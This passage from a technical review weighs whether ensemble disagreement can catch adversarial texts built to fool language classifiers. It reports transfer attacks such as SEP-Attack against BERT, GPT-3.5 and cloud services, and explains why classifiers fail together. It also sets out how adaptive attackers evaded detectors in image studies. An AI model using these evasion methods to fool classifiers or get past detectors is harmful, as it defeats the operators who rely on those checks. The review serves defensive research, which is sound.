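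A false alarm can still be useful if it reveals an ordinary mistake. When Shroff set aside the Yelp reviews on which a RoBERTa classifier had low confidence, the classifier's accuracy rose from 82.2% on all the reviews to 88.9% on the rest. The gain may be somewhat overstated because Shroff chose the threshold on the same reviews. But an operator who wants accurate labels has a reason to check low-confidence texts even if nobody has tampered with them.

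## Texts built to fool several classifiers at once

Disagreement cannot flag a text if every classifier, altered copy or dropout run returns the same wrong label. The texts in SEPP's tests targeted only one classifier in the ensemble, so the others could often return a different label. An attacker who expects an ensemble can instead build texts that fool several classifiers.

### SEP-Attack's results

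SEP-Attack, a 2026 program by Liu and colleagues, alters texts to fool a group of surrogate models, then tests them on a victim model that it didn't query while altering them. In the main tests, the victim was BERT, an LSTM or a convolutional network. The surrogates were four other classifiers, always including ALBERT and RoBERTa, which are closely related to BERT.

The table compares its success rates with those of two earlier transfer attacks. One runs TextFooler on a group of surrogates, and the other, HAWR, applies a ready-made list of word replacements.

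| Victim and texts | TextFooler on surrogates | HAWR | SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film-review sentences | 19.1% | 38.0% | 70.2% |
| BERT, Yelp | 27.5% | 42.7% | 93.0% |
| BERT, IMDB | 37.4% | 25.9% | 99.1% |
| Alibaba Cloud, Yelp | 18.6% | 9.8% | 64.1% |
| Google Cloud, Yelp | 16.5% | 18.6% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Yelp | 9.1% | 12.2% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Yelp | 16.8% | 22.3% | 72.9% |
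| GPT-3.5, Yelp | 16.3% | 14.5% | 64.4% |

Success rates against the LSTM and the convolutional network were similar, between 76% and nearly 100% on reviews. The tests on Alibaba's and Google's commercial services used only 100 reviews, so the success rates there could easily be off by ten points.

The results for large language models are surprising because all the surrogates were much smaller models of older types. The three large language models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

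SEP-Attack gets up to ten tries at each text, which raises its success rates. If the ten versions of a film-review sentence succeeded independently, each would have to work only 11% of the time to produce the 70.2% in the table. If they all worked or failed together, the rate for a single version would be 70.2%. The true rate is probably in between. An attacker who can see the victim's labels can try all ten, but someone trying to move a published index can't tell which version worked.

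Liu and colleagues don't report having people check whether the altered texts kept their meaning. One of their examples changes "wonderful" to "extraordinaire", which leaves a film review just as favourable, but another changes "good" performances to "adequate" ones, which is fainter praise. If several classifiers give fainter praise a lower score, the lower scores aren't necessarily a shared mistake.

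Existing defences helped only a little on IMDB. SEP-Attack succeeded 85.4% of the time against an adversarially trained BERT and 97.9% against SHIELD, a defence that gives BERT several output layers and mixes their answers at random. SHIELD is a kind of ensemble, but its output layers all use the same BERT representation of the text, so a misleading representation can affect all of them.

### How often five classifiers fail together

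Liu and colleagues report how often the victim classifier failed, but not how often it and all the surrogates failed on the same text. An ensemble's ability to flag adversarial text through disagreement depends on this joint failure rate, which can vary greatly even when each classifier's own failure rate stays the same.

Suppose an attack fools each of five classifiers on 20% of texts. If their failures are independent, the share of texts on which all five fail is

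0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032%

But suppose that once a text has fooled one classifier, it has a 70% chance of fooling the next, and so on. Then the share is

0.2 × 0.7⁴ = 0.048, or 4.8%

Suppose each classifier is fooled by 20% of an attacker's texts. If failures are independent, each added classifier correctly labels 80% of the texts that fooled all the others, and about 0.03% of texts fool all five. If failures are dependent and each added classifier correctly labels only 30% of those texts, about 4.8% fool all five, which is 150 times as many. An attacker who can choose which texts to post would then need about 21 attempts to find one that fools all five, instead of about 3,100. Bringing the rate back down to roughly 0.03% would take about 19 classifiers.

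Classifiers' failures can be dependent because some texts are easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack fools each of five classifiers on 65% of the easiest quarter of texts and on 5% of the rest. Each classifier fails on 20% of texts overall, and all five fail on 2.9%, even if their failures on any given text are independent.

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that a trained model could predict which texts were easy to attack, even for a classifier it hadn't encountered before. The classifiers' uncertainty didn't predict this well. However, a predictor trained on one attack program didn't work well for another, so a text that is easy to attack with TextFooler may not be easy to attack with every program.

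### Why classifiers make the same mistakes

The tokeniser mattered most among the differences that Yuan and colleagues tested across their 63 classifiers. Their detailed results for the PWWS attack on news articles show how much variety each change provides.

Texts that fooled one word-based classifier fooled another 39% to 50% of the time, but fooled classifiers that process text letter by letter only about 22% of the time. This may be because a rare synonym is an unfamiliar token to many word-based classifiers, while a letter-based classifier can still recognise parts of it.

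The type of network mattered too. Texts built against an LSTM fooled other LSTMs 44.8% of the time, convolutional networks 35.3% and the BERT family 19.0%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the BERT family's resistance partly to the way these models spread attention over more words.

Changing only the word vectors made little difference. Texts built to fool classifiers that used GloVe, a common set of word vectors, fooled classifiers using GloVe 50.3% of the time and classifiers using word2vec, another set, 48.9% of the time. An ensemble whose members differ only in their word vectors would therefore have very little variety.

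#### Misleading patterns in the training data

Even very different classifiers can learn the same accidental pattern if they train on the same texts. In the film reviews that Yuan and colleagues used, "toilet" was associated only with negative reviews and "bathroom" only with positive ones. These associations are probably accidents of a small collection, but a classifier can't easily separate them from real signs of sentiment.

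Yuan and colleagues tested how far such patterns could explain transfer. They made a list of word replacements by counting how often each word appeared with each label in the training data, without using any classifier. When they used the list to change up to 30% of the words in film reviews, the altered reviews fooled the 63 classifiers 79.0% of the time on average and BERT 45.1% of the time. HAWR, which also uses the predictions of six surrogate classifiers, raised these figures to 87.7% and 58.3%. The list was much less effective on news articles, where its average success rate was 39.6%, compared with 69.0% for HAWR.

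Some of the replacements also change the opinion, such as "average" to "mediocre", so these success rates overstate how often the classifiers are wrong. Other replacements preserve the opinion. Yuan and colleagues and Enhos and colleagues both found that changing "brilliant" to "brainy" caused a classifier to label a positive film review as negative, although they used different review collections and attacked different models.

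An attack on a shared pattern can fool even a very large ensemble. Yuan and colleagues print three news items that fooled all 63 classifiers. One of them changed only a single word, so that lawmakers had decided to "contract" the space agency's budget instead of to "cut" it. News has four possible labels, so the classifiers could still have disagreed about which wrong one to choose, whereas with only positive and negative labels they would all have agreed.

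An operator can fairly easily choose classifiers with different tokenisers and networks, but separately collected and labelled training data is harder to find. General language models aren't trained on one particular set of labelled reviews, but SEP-Attack's success against GPT-3.5 suggests that this isn't enough to protect them.

### Attackers who know about the detector

SEP-Attack wasn't designed to evade a detector, and Liu and colleagues didn't test it against one. Most of the evidence about attackers who try to evade detectors comes from work on images, where researchers have repeatedly defeated detectors that did well in their developers' own tests.

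Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors on handwritten digits and small colour photos. They used a stronger attack than the detectors' developers had, so six of the detectors were much less effective than reported, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for each detector, they got past all ten.

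The most resistant detector used dropout variance, the kind of disagreement that ADDMU later applied to text. It caught 95% of attacks on the photos when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it, it still caught 60% of the altered images. They then searched for images that many dropout runs would all get wrong in the same way, and this search succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to the photos had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

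The failed first attempt is a reason to be cautious about RS&V and VoteTRANS, because their tests against informed attackers also used adapted versions of existing attack programs.

#### Combining weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. One case was an ensemble of 21 classifiers for handwritten digits, one trained on all ten digits and 20 on smaller groups of them. The ensemble's developers had treated disagreement among the classifiers as a sign of an attack.

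He et al. defeated the disagreement check on every image they tried, altering each one so that the general classifier and all the relevant specialists agreed on a wrong digit. The changes were small, though on average 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier.

They also tested feature squeezing, which compares a classifier's outputs for an image and for simplified copies of it, much as RS&V does with altered copies of a text. The altered colour photos that evaded feature squeezing had a lower average suspicion score than the ordinary photos (0.168 versus 0.225).

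Finally, they combined three separately developed detectors and treated an image as adversarial if any of them flagged it. Evading all three required changes only 60% larger than those needed with no detector. Detectors can share weaknesses, as classifiers do, and images built to evade one of the three also evaded another 18% to 96% of the time.

#### Detection compared with classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Suppose a detector labels the original input correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either labels it correctly or rejects it. One can then build a classifier that never rejects anything and correctly labels every version within ε/2.

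To illustrate the proof, suppose distance is the number of changed words and a detector is reliable for up to four changes. A classifier can use this detector to label texts with up to two changed words. It first runs the detector on the text and uses the label if there is one. If the detector rejects the text, the classifier searches all the texts within two changes of it until the detector accepts one. The search always succeeds, because the original is among those texts and the detector accepts it. Any text the search finds is within 2 + 2 = 4 changes of the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly.

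A claim to detect attacks of a certain size is therefore a claim that a classifier can withstand attacks half that size. The search would usually take far too long with images, but the comparison is still a useful check. Tramèr applied it to 14 published image detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy under attacks that reduced the best known classifier's accuracy to 30%. The theorem doesn't prove such claims false, but most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks, which is a more likely explanation for the results than 12 major advances that nobody had noticed.

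### How far the image results apply to text

Tramèr's proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going directly from A to C is never farther than going through B. The number of changed words obeys it, so the theorem applies to text as well as images. The search is also more practical for short texts. A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word has about 12,300 versions with one or two changed words, few enough for a program to try them all.

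However, most tests on text allow only close synonyms of the original words, and a close synonym of a close synonym may be too far from the original. Changing "good" to "fine" or "fine" to "passable" may be acceptable, but changing "good" to "passable" weakens the opinion. The search in Tramèr's proof could take both steps and reach a text that the detector's tests never covered. The theorem therefore can't directly convert a detection rate for synonym swaps into a claim about classification.

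The experimental results are harder to apply to text, because an attacker can't change words by tiny amounts. The near-perfect success rates on images therefore don't show that an attacker could evade a text detector as often.

Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, found that detectors designed for images didn't work well on text, and developed one for text that examines the numbers a classifier uses to represent a whole passage. An attack has to change certain combinations of these numbers to flip the label, but replacing whole words tends to change other combinations too. A simple second classifier can learn to detect these extra changes. The detector performed poorly on images, where the changes to the input are smaller.

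Attackers who knew about this detector could only produce attacks a fraction as strong as the originals. This is some evidence that attackers have less room to adapt with text, though Carlini and Wagner's experience with dropout shows that a better-designed attack might be more effective.

### What evasion costs the attacker

A detector can be useful even if a determined attacker can evade it, as long as evasion takes enough extra effort. In *Con-Detect*, Ali, Khan and colleagues (2023) tested this with a detector that measures how much each word contributes to the classifier's answer. They ran TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS against several kinds of classifier, including BERT, on film reviews and news. Some attackers didn't know about the detector, some did, and some adapted their attacks to it.

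*Con-Detect* reports that the detector reduced attack success rates from 100% to 0% in the best cases and to about 70% in the worst. Even in the worst case, the attacks needed twice as many queries and changed 50% more words.

If the query figure is an average over all attempts, each successful text would take nearly three times as many queries as before, though an attack that normally needs 30 queries would still need fewer than 90. The extra word changes may be a greater obstacle, because people become more suspicious as more words change. An attack that changed 13 words in an IMDB review would have to change about 20.

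More recent evidence from images also suggests that attacks succeed less often when they must avoid detection. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) made six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and measured how much the classifier's answer changed. This separated attacked images from ordinary ones with an AUC of 83%. Flagging images with low confidence gave an AUC of only 37%, worse than guessing, because the attacks tended to make the classifier more confident, as far-boundary attacks do with text. An attacker who also tried to keep the classifier's answer stable under such changes could evade the check, but with a much lower success rate.

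A lower success rate matters most to an attacker who needs to change the label of one particular headline. Attackers who use surrogates are the least affected by needing extra queries, because they do nearly all the searching on their own computers. Keeping the ensemble's membership secret may help, but SEP-Attack succeeded against Google's and Alibaba's services, so an attacker doesn't always need to know which model a service uses.

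The operator also has to run every classifier on every text, whether or not anyone is attacking. Labelling eight million posts with five classifiers would take 40 million runs, while an attacker has to process only the posts they want to alter.
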